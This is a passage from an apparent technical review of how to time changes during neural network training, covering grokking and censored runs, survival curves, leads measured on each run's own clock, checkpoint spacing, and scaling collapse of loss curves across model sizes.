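These results don't show that larger models generally change later. Another of the study's measures, the disappearance of a related signal, follows no clear order by size. It starts at step 20,000 in the model with 70 million parameters, step 71,000 at 160 million and step 25,000 at 410 million. The change tracked by a third measure starts earlier in larger models, at step 58,000 with 14 million parameters and step 11,000 with 1.4 billion. The study has one run per size. Its measures describe how the weights move, so we can't infer from them when a model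 acquires an ability.

### Memorising first or generalising first

In the examples so far, whether a single change is visible depends on the budget. A run can also contain two changes, and if it stops between them, only the first is visible. In grokking, for example, a network fits its training examples long before it can solve new ones. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) studies how this delay depends on model size.

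Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers on division modulo a prime number p, using half of all possible questions for training and the rest for testing. The generalisation time is the number of epochs until the model gets 99% of the test questions right. To measure memorisation separately, they also trained models on data with the same amount of information but random answers, which no rule can predict. The memorisation time is the number of epochs until a model gets 99% of these training examples right.

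The times needed to memorise and to generalise both fall as models grow, but memorisation time falls faster. Small models generalise before they could have memorised the examples, so they show no delay, while larger ones memorise first and generalise later, which is called grokking. Across ten primes, the model size at which the two times cross had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the smallest size at which all ten seeds showed a delay. That smallest size was typically about a third below the crossing, so the crossing predicts the trend better than the exact value.

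As long as the runs are long enough to show both changes, this threshold comes from the learning process, not the budget. Shorter runs would suggest a different threshold. For p = 113, the study's fitted formulas give roughly the following times, which we can use to work out what a developer would see after only 40 epochs.

| Parameters | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise | After 40 epochs |
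|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 880 | 170 | Neither |
| 400,000 | 25 | 57 | Memorisation only |
| 1 million | 7 | 21 | Generalisation |

After 40 epochs, the ability to solve new questions seems to emerge between 400,000 and a million parameters, but all three models would have it after 200 epochs.

The formulas also predict that the two times never cross for primes above about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), so no model size would grok consistently there. Song and Ye found five cases of consistent grokking at p = 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. Censoring can't explain the absence at p = 199, where only three of the 190 runs ended without a clear result. The model generalised without delay in 157 of the 190.

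Unfinished runs affect the study's averages more. Training stopped after at most 5,000 epochs, and 1,076 of the 4,400 memorisation runs had not reached 99% by then. Song and Ye left these runs out of the averages, which makes memorisation look faster than it is wherever some runs were too slow to finish. They acknowledge that the averages describe only runs that finished within the limit. They treated the grokking delay more strictly, marking the result as censored rather than as a delay of zero if a model had not generalised when training stopped.

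### Longer runs and survival curves

The most direct remedy is to train for longer. In the 5-billion-token example, this would take little extra compute, because the censored models are the small ones. Training the 100-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 0.03% of the compute for the 10-billion-parameter model. Longer training takes far more compute if the large models are the ones that change late. Adding steps to a finished run also differs from planning a longer one, because the learning rate may already have fallen too low for the change to happen.

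If longer runs aren't possible, researchers can still record a missing change as "not by 2 billion tokens" instead of "absent", and include it in their estimates. If the rate h is constant, its best estimate is the number of observed changes divided by the total training time of all runs, counting each run up to its change or its end. Suppose ten runs are planned to last 4 billion tokens each. Three change after 1, 2 and 3 billion tokens, and seven end without changing. The total is 34 billion tokens, so the estimated rate is 3/34 per billion and the estimated average wait is about 11 billion. Averaging only the three runs that changed would give 2 billion.

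A survival curve shows the share of runs that have not yet changed, and it doesn't require a constant rate. Each time a run changes, the Kaplan–Meier method, which Aquino-Michaels uses, lowers the curve by the fraction of runs still under observation that changed. In a hypothetical set of ten runs, one changes at 1 billion tokens, which lowers the curve to 90%. Four end at 2 billion without a change. One of the remaining five changes at 3 billion, which lowers the curve by a fifth to 72%, and the other four reach 4 billion unchanged. The estimated share that changes by 4 billion tokens is therefore 28%. Counting two changes in ten runs would give 20%, because it treats the four short runs as if they had reached 4 billion tokens unchanged.

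The method assumes that the end of a run has nothing to do with whether a change was coming. A developer who abandons runs that seem stuck violates this assumption. Combining different model sizes in one curve also violates it when size determines run length, so each size needs its own curve or a statistical model that includes size. In the recurrent-memory study, some runs became unstable and fell below chance. Aquino-Michaels treated them as censored at that point, but noted that a joint model of collapse and success might be better.

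A survival curve also can't extend past the longest run. If a thousand 100-million-parameter models were each trained on 2 billion tokens and none changed, the constant-rate formula would put the chance of a change by 5 billion tokens below 1%. But in the invented example, these models always change at 5 billion tokens, so a single run of that length would have shown the change.

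## Measuring each run on its own clock

A lead is the training time between a change inside a model and the later change in its behaviour. Suppose that in a small model an internal structure forms at step 2,500, and the model learns the task that depends on it at step 5,500. A larger model goes through the same stages in a tenth of the steps, so its structure forms at step 250 and it learns the task at step 550. If both runs have a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the small model's structure first shows up at step 3,000 and its ability at step 6,000. In the larger model, both first show up at step 1,000, so the lead seems to vanish. The ability also seems to arrive abruptly, because a rise that takes 2,000 steps in the small model takes 200 in the larger one and fits between two checkpoints.

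The models in the two graphs differ only in speed, but a reader could wrongly conclude from them that the structure comes first only in small models, or that size makes learning sudden. Researchers can check for a difference in speed by measuring each run on its own clock, which means dividing the lead by another time from the same run.

### What to divide the lead by

Let t₁ be the step at which the internal change happens and t₂ the step at which behaviour changes. The table shows five measures for the example, assuming that both runs last 100,000 steps with a million tokens per step, and that the models have 100 million and 1 billion parameters.

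| Measure | Formula | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | t₂ − t₁ | 3,000 steps | 300 steps |
| Share of the run | (t₂ − t₁) / run length | 3% | 0.3% |
| Tokens per parameter | tokens in the lead / parameters | 30 | 0.3 |
| Relative lead | (t₂ − t₁) / t₂ | 55% | 55% |
| Log ratio | ln(t₂ / t₁) | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Multiplying t₁ and t₂ by the same constant changes the lead but not the relative lead or the log ratio, because the constant cancels. The share of the run stays the same only if the run length also changes by that factor, and tokens per parameter stays the same only if the number of parameters also changes by that factor.

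Dividing by run length doesn't change comparisons between Pythia models, because all their runs are equally long. If a lead shrinks tenfold in steps between two models, from 14,300 to 1,430, it also shrinks tenfold as a share of the run, from 10% to 1%.

When runs differ in length, the share of a run completed before a change occurs depends on when the developer chose to stop. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) describes a first phase of 84 billion tokens, in which the behaviour it tracks mostly settles. That is 4% of the model's run of about 2 trillion tokens, but it would be 28% of a Pythia run. Dividing by run length makes more sense for changes that depend on the learning-rate schedule, because developers usually stretch the schedule over the planned run. A change that needs a low learning rate should then come at a similar share of each run.

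Measuring training in tokens per parameter can create a trend where there is none. Trott's 1-back heads appear in Pythia after about 2 billion tokens at every model size. That is about 150 tokens per parameter for the 14-million-parameter model and 5 for the 410-million-parameter model, so the larger model would seem to learn them 30 times faster.

Some other changes in Pythia also happen at about the same steps across model sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how far the models' representations of linguistic tasks shift between checkpoints. At all five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, the shift grows until about step 1,000, stays level until about step 10,000 and then declines. For changes like these, training steps already provide a common clock, so there is no shrinking window to correct.

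The relative lead and the log ratio carry the same information on different scales. When t₂/t₁ increases from 10 to 100, the relative lead rises only from 90% to 99%, while the log ratio doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. If the internal change comes very early, the relative lead is close to its ceiling of 100% and barely changes even when t₂/t₁ changes a lot.

### A collapse before the ability

A study of small transformers shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained models of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once. The tasks ranged from copying characters to multiplication, and each had three levels of difficulty.

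The internal measure, RankMe, estimates how many dimensions a model's activations occupy. It takes the activations in the last layer on 200 examples of a task and computes their singular values, which give the spread along each independent direction. With pᵢ as each direction's share of the total,

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

RankMe equals k when k directions have equal shares. Between steps 200 and 1,000, RankMe fell sharply for every task at every size, then recovered. On hard tasks, accuracy rose only later. Billa counts a task as acquired at the first step where accuracy reaches 50% and stays there for three checkpoints.

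In the second level of modular arithmetic, the model finds the remainder after division by 7, 11 or 13. The smallest model acquired this skill at step 6,500 and the largest at step 3,500. The next table assumes that the collapse came at step 500 in both.

| | 405,000 parameters | 151 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Step 6,500 | Step 3,500 |
| Lead | 6,000 steps | 3,000 steps |
| Share of the scheduled run | 6% | 1.5% |
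| Share of the actual run | 6% | 17% |
| Relative lead | 92% | 86% |
| t₂ / t₁ | 13 | 7 |

Billa scheduled the largest model's run for 200,000 steps but stopped it at 18,000 to save compute. As a fraction of the scheduled length, the larger model's lead is a quarter of the smaller one's; as a fraction of the actual length, it is almost three times as large. This difference has nothing to do with learning, because at step 3,500 the learning rate under the 200,000-step schedule was still within 0.1% of its peak.

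Here the collapse stays at step 500 by assumption, and only the acquisition comes earlier in the larger model. The lead in steps halves and t₂/t₁ falls by almost half, but the relative lead hardly changes because it is already near its ceiling. A nearly constant relative lead can therefore look like pure rescaling when it isn't. If the larger model had gone through the same stages 1.9 times faster, its collapse would also have moved, to about step 270.

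The uncertainty about when the collapse happened is also larger than the difference between the models. The relative lead ranges from 85 to 97% for the smallest model and from 71 to 94% for the largest, depending on where the collapse is placed between steps 200 and 1,000. Billa reports that the collapse fell in the same range of steps at every size, which is evidence against rescaling. The learning rate may have set this timing, since it climbed to its peak over the first 1,000 steps in every run.

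The speed-up also can't be attributed to size alone, because the three larger models had a peak learning rate a third of that of the three smaller ones, and the step at which a model learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds. The time to learn three-digit addition showed no clear trend with size, and the largest model was the slowest, at 13,000 steps compared with 7,500 for the smallest.

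### Tasks with no lead and one with a long lead

On easy tasks, Billa found no detectable lead in the larger models, because they acquired the tasks during the collapse. Some of these cases depend on the criterion. The parity task has two possible answers, "odd" and "even", so guessing gives 50%. A model that always answers "less" when comparing two-digit numbers is right 49% of the time. The largest model "acquired" this comparison at step 100, the first checkpoint after the start, possibly partly by chance. Copying, reversing and sorting don't have this problem, and the models also learned them early.

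For the hard tasks at the second level, the collapse came first in all 54 combinations of task, size and seed. But almost any early event would pass this test, since Billa classed tasks as hard because they took thousands of steps, and the collapse comes before step 1,000 on every task.

Billa also trained a simple decoder to read the correct next token from the models' activations. Just before the smallest model acquired two-digit addition, the decoder got 75% of tokens right, while the model got 43% of whole answers right. Billa takes such gaps as evidence that the model has information it cannot yet use. But most of this gap could come from scoring the decoder on single tokens and the model on whole answers. If errors were independent, 75% per digit would give 56% on two-digit answers and 42% on three-digit ones. The scoring difference explains less of the gap on modular arithmetic, where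 answers have at most two digits.

Billa's example of a hard task for Pythia is logical deduction, which requires working out an order from several clues. The 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. The collapse was deepest at step 32, and RankMe had recovered by step 1,000.

Billa gives the lead as about 49,000 steps, which matches the interval from the recovery to step 50,000. With the 50% criterion used for the small models, the lead would be about 142,000 steps. The relative lead is 98% or 99%, but the same early collapse occurred on seven easier sets of prompts, with no sign that it preceded the abilities they tested. The long lead on logical deduction may therefore show only that the model learned the task late.

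### The same runs under another criterion

Billa also recorded the log-probability of the correct answers, which passed the midpoint between its initial and final values 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. The table gives the share of hard-task cases, across all three levels, in which the collapse came before the change in behaviour.

| Parameters | Accuracy reaches 50% | Log-probability halfway to its final value | Log-probability 90% of the way |
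|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| 25.2 million | 89% | 33% | 100% |
| 85 million | 89% | 22% | 100% |

In the middle column, the lead seems to disappear as models grow, although the runs and the collapse are the same as in the other columns. The smallest model acquired the second level of modular arithmetic at step 6,500, so a point 3 to 15 times earlier falls between steps 430 and 2,200. The model with 85 million parameters acquired it at step 3,600, which puts the same range at steps 240 to 1,200. That is almost the same as the range for the collapse, so faster learning has moved the midpoint into the collapse.

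Billa prefers accuracy because at the midpoint the models still got only 0 to 15% of answers right. A rough calculation supports this choice. If an untrained model spreads its probability evenly over the 41 possible characters and a trained one is nearly certain, the midpoint corresponds to a probability of about 16% for each correct character. Learning only that the answer consists of digits raises the probability to 10%, which is 38% of the way from the initial to the final log-probability. A continuous score avoids the threshold problem in the mirage argument, but a criterion placed halfway up it may mark when a model learned the answer format rather than the arithmetic.

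### How the lead grows with training time

With many runs that learn at different speeds, researchers can fit the formula

lead = C × t₂^a

where a is the slope on logarithmic axes. If a = 1, the lead is always the same share of t₂, as pure rescaling requires. If a = 0, the lead is a fixed delay.

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) fitted this formula to small transformers, each with about 290,000 parameters, that learned arithmetic modulo 97. Xu varied their speed through the learning rate, over a 300-fold range. The internal signal is the commutator defect. To compute it, Xu applied two training updates in both orders, measured the distance between the resulting weights, and divided by the sizes of the updates. The order makes no difference where the loss changes in a simple way around the current weights. Xu dated the signal to the first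 measurement that exceeded both 20 and ten times its early value, and grokking to the step where test accuracy reached 90%.

The exponent was 1.27 ± 0.03. The relative lead rose from 24% at a high learning rate to 95% at the lowest, and Xu concludes that the advance warning grows faster than training time.

But t₂ appears on both sides of the formula, because the lead is t₂ − t₁. The table shows the effect in three invented cases, where t₂ is 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 steps.

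| What stays constant | t₁ | Lead | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proportions | 500, 1,000, 2,000 | 500, 1,000, 2,000 | 1 |
| The delay | 500, 1,500, 3,500 | 500, 500, 500 | 0 |
| The step of the internal change | 500, 500, 500 | 500, 1,500, 3,500 | 1.6, then 1.2 |

In the last row, the internal change is unrelated to t₂, yet the exponent is above 1. More generally, if t₁ grows more slowly than t₂, the lead grows more than in proportion to t₂. The exponent then falls towards 1 as runs get slower, so no single power law describes the data.

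A second paper, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026), lists the individual runs, so we can see how much this matters. It applied the method to SCAN, a task in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Eleven runs gave an exponent of 1.18, and the fit accounted for 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the lead.

Suppose we replace the signal's onset in all 11 runs with step 1,340, the geometric mean of the original onsets. The onset now contains no information about when a run will grok, yet the exponent rises to 1.35 and the fit still accounts for 96% of the variation. We would therefore expect even an unrelated early event to give an exponent above 1 and a close fit.

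Fitting the onset itself avoids the problem. In the SCAN runs, t₁ grows roughly as t₂^0.28, though the fit accounts for only 56% of the variation. When grokking takes ten times longer, the signal comes about 1.9 times later, which is neither pure rescaling nor a fixed delay. Some of the link may arise because a low learning rate slows both changes. At one learning rate, three seeds grokked at steps 1,800, 4,000 and 16,000, and their signals began at steps 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500 respectively.

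The published formula also fails for the slowest SCAN run. That run grokked at step 115,000, but the formula predicts a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the signal before the start of training. Xu reports a third exponent, 1.13, for a task about nested brackets. Its standard error is 0.10, so it is compatible with 1, and an earlier fit to three of the six learning rates gave 0.91.

The fit also depends on which runs are included. In the modular arithmetic study, four operations grokked at every learning rate, giving 72 runs with three seeds per setting, but only 43 of those runs had a detectable signal. A logarithmic fit can't include a lead of zero or less. The signal also appeared, though more weakly, on two operations that never grokked. Xu found better evidence that the signal is connected with grokking by restricting the weight updates to a few directions taken from an earlier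 run. Partial restriction delayed grokking, while an equally strong restriction to random directions had little effect.

### A lead that kept its proportions

The lead comes much closer to a constant share in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026). Howe trained two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages and tracked two changes. Internally, the models formed a previous-token attention head, which induction heads rely on. Behaviourally, they gained the ability to use repetition to predict the text.

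Across 30 seeds with the same settings, the ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, with a median lead of 975 steps. The runs' speeds are too similar to show whether the lead is a fixed number of steps or a fixed share of the steps taken for the ability to appear. A constant share of 15.7% would give leads of about 890 to 1,160 steps, and the observed leads ranged from 825 to 1,125.

Howe therefore changed the speed of training. Halving the learning rate made the lead 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long, so the lead is not a fixed number of steps. Across 80 runs, the time to learn the ability varied threefold, but the internal change came at a median of 84.3% of that time. The middle half of the runs lay between 82.5% and 86.5%.

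Howe found this proportion only after looking at the data, then tested it on five new runs with a different learning rate. The ability appeared at 1.16 to 1.23 times the step of the internal change, compared with a predicted 1.19. Howe counted any ratio from 1.11 to 1.36 as a success, so the closeness of the results to the prediction is more informative than the fact that all five runs passed.

Howe concludes that "the gap is a fraction, not a clock" and that no external unit of time determines it, but tokens multiplied by the learning rate come close. Halving the batch also halves the tokens per step, so the lead grew only 1.18-fold in tokens. Measured in tokens times learning rate, the two changes lengthen the lead by only about 14% and 18%. The runs varied little in model size, and one group used a different internal signal, so the constant share may not hold for larger models or other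 abilities.

Xu and Howe both report leads in steps and as a share of t₂, and Howe tests which of the two stays constant. None of the studies discussed here names this comparison or treats it as a standard check on claims about model size.

### Checkpoints close enough together

No formula can recover a lead that falls between two checkpoints. If checkpoints are s steps apart and the lead is shorter than s, the chance that one of them falls within it is lead/s. A model that learns ten times faster has a tenth of the chance. If each checkpoint instead comes at q times the step of the one before, the chance is

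ln(t₂/t₁) / ln q

which depends only on the log ratio and is the same for fast and slow models. With Howe's ratio of 1.19 and checkpoints at every doubling, it is 25%.

To be sure of detecting such a lead, one needs each checkpoint to be at no more than 1.19 times the step number of the previous one. About 40 checkpoints would cover steps 100 to 100,000 this way. Evenly spaced checkpoints would have to be 19 steps apart to match this spacing at step 100, so covering the same range would take more than 5,000 of them.

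Pythia's early checkpoints, about a factor of two apart, are too sparse to show reliably that an internal change came before the ability. In the five Pythia runs that Howe examined, the previous-token head had formed by step 512, when the models could still barely copy. By step 1,000, they could copy. We can see that the head formed first only because a checkpoint happened to fall between the two changes.

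The gaps between checkpoints are wider in OLMo-2, the second generation of the OLMo models. At 1 billion tokens, the model had the head but not the ability, and at 21 billion, the next checkpoint Howe used, it had both. The head's lead over the ability could be anything from close to zero to about 20 billion tokens. A relative lead calculated from these two points would be 95%, but that number reflects how far apart the checkpoints are.

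Interpolating between checkpoints gives times that look more precise but depend on the curve one assumes. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) interpolates scores to date changes in public models and uses an internal signal to predict when an ability will appear. The median error ranges from 4.4% to 13%, depending on the threshold and on whether the interpolation is linear or logarithmic.

A search window set in steps can also exclude longer lags. Wang and colleagues compared the timing of two internal signals in Pythia by looking for one within 32,000 steps on either side of the other. In the 410-million-parameter model, the median lag was 24,000 steps. The search would have missed a lag of 40,000 steps in a slower model.

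### A delay that only the larger model had

Measuring each run on its own clock can also show that two models differ in more than speed. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers to continue abstract patterns. The model sees an example such as "cat dog cat" or "cat dog dog", then two new words, and has to continue the sequence by the same rule.

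The researchers wanted to know whether a model represents the rule separately from the words. They calculated the average difference between its activations under the two rules and added it to the activations for a new prompt. They counted a flip if the answer switched to the one the other rule would give. A high flip rate means the model has a general representation of the rule and uses it.

One experiment compared a model with 530,000 parameters and one with 85.9 million, using only 50 different words. When the small model's accuracy levelled off, its flip rate was already 96%. The large model reached 95% accuracy much sooner, but its flip rate was still 0% at that point and didn't rise until about 6.5 times as far into training.

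Here the internal mechanism comes after the behaviour, so the log ratio is negative in the large model (about −1.9) and close to zero in the small one. Multiplying all the times in a run by a constant can't turn one ratio into the other. Checkpoint spacing is also unlikely to explain the difference, because the small model learned more slowly, so a proportional delay would have covered more steps and been easier to see.

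Li and Webb suggest that the large model has room for a shortcut based on word statistics, which solves the task before the general rule develops. In Song and Ye's similar account of grokking, memorisation speeds up more with size than generalisation does. When two processes speed up by different factors, the relative lead of one over the other changes, and their order can change too.

The comparison covers only two sizes, which also differ in depth, width and number of attention heads. The delay also depends on the data. With 500 or more different words, the large model's accuracy and flip rate rose together.

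## When rescaled training curves coincide

Dividing a lead by another time from the same run compares only two points in each run. A stricter check rescales the whole training curve. If the curves for models of different sizes then coincide, the models followed the same course of learning at different speeds. Apart from speed, model size matters only where the curves still differ. Physicists call this scaling collapse and use it, for example, to show that model magnets of different sizes follow one law near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism.

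For neural networks, the evidence concerns the loss. Before rescaling, loss curves differ between model sizes. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that improvement slows abruptly early in a language model's training, and that larger models reach a lower loss before the slowdown and improve faster after it.

### Setting the end of every run to 1

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on two kinds of sequence, the pixels of small greyscale images and the characters in records of chess games. The models all had three layers but differed in width. For each size, they estimated the compute-optimal run length, at which no other model size would reach a lower loss with the same training compute. On chess, this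 length grew almost in proportion to model size, as the number of parameters to the power 1.02.

They then measured time as the fraction x of the run completed, and rescaled the loss:

normalised loss at x = (loss at x − L₀) / (loss at the end − L₀)

L₀ is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large the model and however long its training, because pixels and moves can't be predicted perfectly. The loss above L₀ is the reducible loss. Qiu and colleagues estimated L₀ by fitting a curve to the final losses.

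Suppose L₀ is 2. A small model has a loss of 3.05 a quarter of the way through its run and 2.80 at the end, and a large model has losses of 2.525 and 2.40 at the same points. The reducible loss falls from 1.05 to 0.80 in the small model and from 0.525 to 0.40 in the large one. The normalised loss at x = 0.25 is 1.31 in both, so they have made the same relative progress. In the experiments, the normalised curves of all sizes nearly coincided over the whole run.

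### Differences smaller than the noise

To judge how closely the curves agree, Qiu and colleagues compared two quantities at each point of the run:

collapse deviation Δ = standard deviation of the normalised loss across sizes and seeds / its mean

noise floor σ = standard deviation of the reducible loss across seeds at one size / its mean

With a constant learning rate, Δ was about as large as σ for most of the run, so most of the remaining variation came from the seeds rather than model size. When the learning rate decayed to zero, Δ fell below σ, in some cases for the whole second half of the run. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse.

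Rescaled curves from models of different sizes can agree better than repeated runs of one model because each run is divided by its own final loss. If a run's reducible loss is 2% above average halfway through and 1.8% above average at the end, the division leaves a deviation of only about 0.2% at the halfway point. A low learning rate late in the run adds little new noise, so the two deviations are more alike and cancel better.

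Δ therefore measures variation after this cancellation, while σ measures it before. When Δ is below σ, any differences between sizes are smaller than the seed noise in the original curves, but they could still exceed the much smaller noise in the normalised curves.

The normalised curves also agree at the end of the run by definition, because each equals 1 there and Δ is therefore zero. For runs with a constant learning rate, Qiu and colleagues prove that if the best loss for each compute budget follows a power law, the curves must also have the same slope at the end. An ordinary scaling law thus guarantees close agreement in the last part of such runs, so the real test is whether the curves agree earlier.

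The test is easier to pass when the noise is large. *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied it to text-to-image models. The researchers rescaled the loss curves of six models and measured Δ and σ for the three smallest, with 60, 120 and 250 million parameters and four seeds each. After the first 15% of training, Δ stayed at or below σ, even with a constant learning rate. But in the 250-million-parameter run, the noise from one batch to the next was four to seven times larger than the improvement over 10,000 steps. The researchers had to smooth Δ and σ to read them. Their result extends collapse to a new kind of model, but with this much noise the test would miss small differences between sizes.

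### Why the curves coincide

With a constant learning rate, the average loss on the image task closely follows the formula

L = L₀ + t^(−m) + p^(−n)

Here t is the number of training tokens so far, p is now the number of parameters, and m and n are positive constants. Choosing suitable units for t and p removes any other constants. The term t^(−m) shrinks as training continues. The term p^(−n) comes from the model's limited size, and further training can't reduce it.

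Training compute is about 6tp, so with a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. This lowers p^(−n) by n% of its value and raises t^(−m) by m% of its value. At the compute-optimal run length, the gain and the loss balance:

m × t^(−m) = n × p^(−n)

Writing r for n/m, the time term at the end of the run is r × p^(−n). At fraction x of the run, it is larger by a factor of x^(−m), so

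reducible loss at x = p^(−n) × (1 + r × x^(−m))

Dividing by the value at x = 1 gives

normalised loss at x = (1 + r × x^(−m)) / (1 + r)

The number of parameters cancels, so models of every size follow the same curve. The two models in the example above fit this formula with r = 1 and m = 0.35.

The cancellation requires the time term and the size term to end every run in the same ratio. Training every model for three times its optimal length also keeps that ratio constant, so a collapse doesn't prove that the runs were compute-optimal. But run length must grow with model size at the right rate. For models trained on chess, Qiu and colleagues tried increasing run length as model size to the power 1.2 instead of 1.02. Across an eightfold range of sizes, this makes the longest run about 12 times as long as the shortest, instead of 8.3 times. The final losses were only slightly worse, but the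 normalised curves separated, and the larger models had lower curves.

A poor choice of learning rate has a similar effect. Qiu and colleagues trained networks without attention on an artificial regression problem. They normally adjusted the learning rate to the width using μP, a set of rules meant to keep training consistent across widths. When they gave all widths the same learning rate, the curves no longer coincided, even for small networks whose final losses were virtually identical. A failed collapse can therefore come from the training settings, and doesn't by itself show that larger models learn differently.

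The formula doesn't describe runs in which the learning rate decays, yet their curves also coincide. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a model of the noise that comes from training on random batches. The noise adds to the loss roughly in proportion to the current learning rate. Its strength relative to the reducible loss depends on the fraction of the run completed but hardly on model size, so a schedule stretched to the length of each run bends all the curves in the same way. The evidence is weaker in two places. The power-law formula fits the chess data less well, and varying the number of layers instead of the width shifted the normalised curves slightly.

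Pythia runs don't meet the condition on run length, since every size trained on 300 billion tokens. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) makes their loss curves coincide by fitting each model's loss as a constant plus a term inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, then subtracting that constant. In the formula above, this removes L₀ + p^(−n) and leaves t^(−m), which is the same for all sizes. The curves then coincide on a shared clock instead of each run's own, but only after subtracting the difference in loss due to size.

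### Families of language models

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, looked for collapse in language models of more practical sizes. They found that the curves collapse only if three things match across sizes: the learning-rate schedule as a function of the fraction of the run completed, the number of training tokens per parameter, and the timescale of the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters).

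AdamW, the optimiser they used, shrinks the parameters slightly at every step (weight decay), so the effect of old updates fades and the parameters behave like a moving average of recent ones. The timescale is roughly the share of the run that this average covers:

timescale = batch size / (learning rate × weight decay × total tokens)

A short timescale lets the model move away from its random starting weights quickly but averages out less noise. Bergsma and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay and batch size separately in models with 610 million parameters. Runs with the same timescale had similar normalised curves, whichever setting they had changed.

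The curves roughly coincided for models from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, about a thousandfold range in compute, when the models had similar timescales and were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers then trained the Celerity family of models, with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, at each of three tokens-per-parameter ratios.

| Tokens per parameter | Agreement between the sizes |
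|---|---|
| 20 | Small differences early in the run |
| 80 | Close agreement |
| 234 | Larger models diverge late in the run |

Bergsma and colleagues attribute the early differences to the warm-up, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises to its peak. The warm-up lasted 375 million tokens in every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is 7% of the smallest model's run but 0.5% of the largest's. The late divergence at 234 tokens per parameter appeared in the training loss, which fell more than expected. The loss on held-out text stayed in line with projections. Someone looking only at the training loss might have concluded that large models start to learn faster late in training.

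The training curves of Meta's Llama-2 models do not coincide when rescaled. The models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were both trained on 2 trillion tokens, which is 286 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and 154 for the larger. Their optimiser timescales also differed.

A collapse also helps to spot faulty runs. In the original run of the 1.8-billion-parameter Celerity model, a rise in the loss was visible only after 90% of training, and only in the smoothed curve. Comparison with the normalised curve of the 500-million-parameter model showed that the run had begun to deviate at about 60%, just when it restarted on a different allocation of computers. The cause was a numerical error that occurred only when the computers processed the batch in pieces of certain sizes. After the team fixed the error and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, the run followed the reference curve.

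The final loss of an unfinished run is unknown, so Bergsma and colleagues divided its loss curve by the value that best aligned it with the smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of training. They used the same idea to choose the weight decay. From partial runs, they predicted the final loss for several values and picked a nearly optimal one after 30% of training at 1.7 billion parameters and after 10% at 3.3 billion.

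Unlike Qiu and colleagues, Bergsma and colleagues divided the whole loss by its final value, without subtracting L₀. According to the formula, curves rescaled this way shouldn't coincide exactly. In the example with L₀ = 2, the rescaled loss a quarter of the way through the run is 1.09 for the small model and 1.05 for the large one, whereas subtracting L₀ first gives 1.31 for both. Yet Bergsma and colleagues found that their curves aligned best without the subtraction, and they leave the reason to future work. Leaving L₀ in also makes differences look smaller. If the large model's reducible loss at that point were 10% too high, its total loss would be only 2% too high.

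### A size threshold under perfect collapse

Even if the loss curves coincide exactly, an ability can still emerge with scale. Suppose a model has the ability once its reducible loss falls to some fixed value c, in line with the threshold that Du and colleagues found for exam questions and mathematics problems. Under the formula, a compute-optimal run ends with a reducible loss of (1 + r) × p^(−n). The ability appears within the run only if this is no larger than c, which means

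p^n ≥ (1 + r)/c

Smaller models finish training without the ability and larger ones acquire it, although all of them follow the same normalised curve. You can't see this threshold in the collapse because normalisation moves the loss c to a different height for each model size, c × p^n / (1 + r). The curve ends at a height of 1, and for small models the threshold is below that, so they never reach it.

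The next table shows the effect for r = 1 and m = n = 0.35, with sizes relative to the smallest model that acquires the ability.

| Relative size | Reducible loss at the end | Height of the threshold on the normalised curve | When the ability appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.24c | 0.45 | Not in this run |
| 0.5 | 1.27c | 0.78 | Not in this run |
| 1 | c | 1 | At the last step |
| 2 | 0.78c | 1.27 | 29% of the run |
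| 4 | 0.62c | 1.62 | 10% of the run |
| 10 | 0.45c | 2.24 | 3% of the run |

Larger models gain the ability after a smaller fraction of their training run. A researcher who looked only at when the ability appears would conclude that model size changes the course of learning, while one who compared only the normalised loss curves would conclude that it doesn't. Both measurements would be correct, but normalised loss measures progress relative to each run's final loss, and in this example the ability depends on the raw loss.

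The threshold depends partly on the training budget. Doubling the length of every run would lower the threshold by 28%, and the curves would still coincide. The model of relative size 0.5 would acquire the ability in a run five times as long, so its failure is due to censoring. But further training can't remove the size term p^(−n), so a model with p^n below 1/c never acquires the ability. With these numbers, that limit is about a seventh of the compute-optimal threshold, so the model of relative size 0.1 is too small.

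The derivation doesn't determine how abrupt the change would look. A graph of finished models shows a step if the ability switches on exactly at c, or a slope if it grows gradually as the loss approaches c. The derivation also doesn't depend on the scoring rule, because c here marks a real difference between models with the ability and models without it.

### From the loss to abilities

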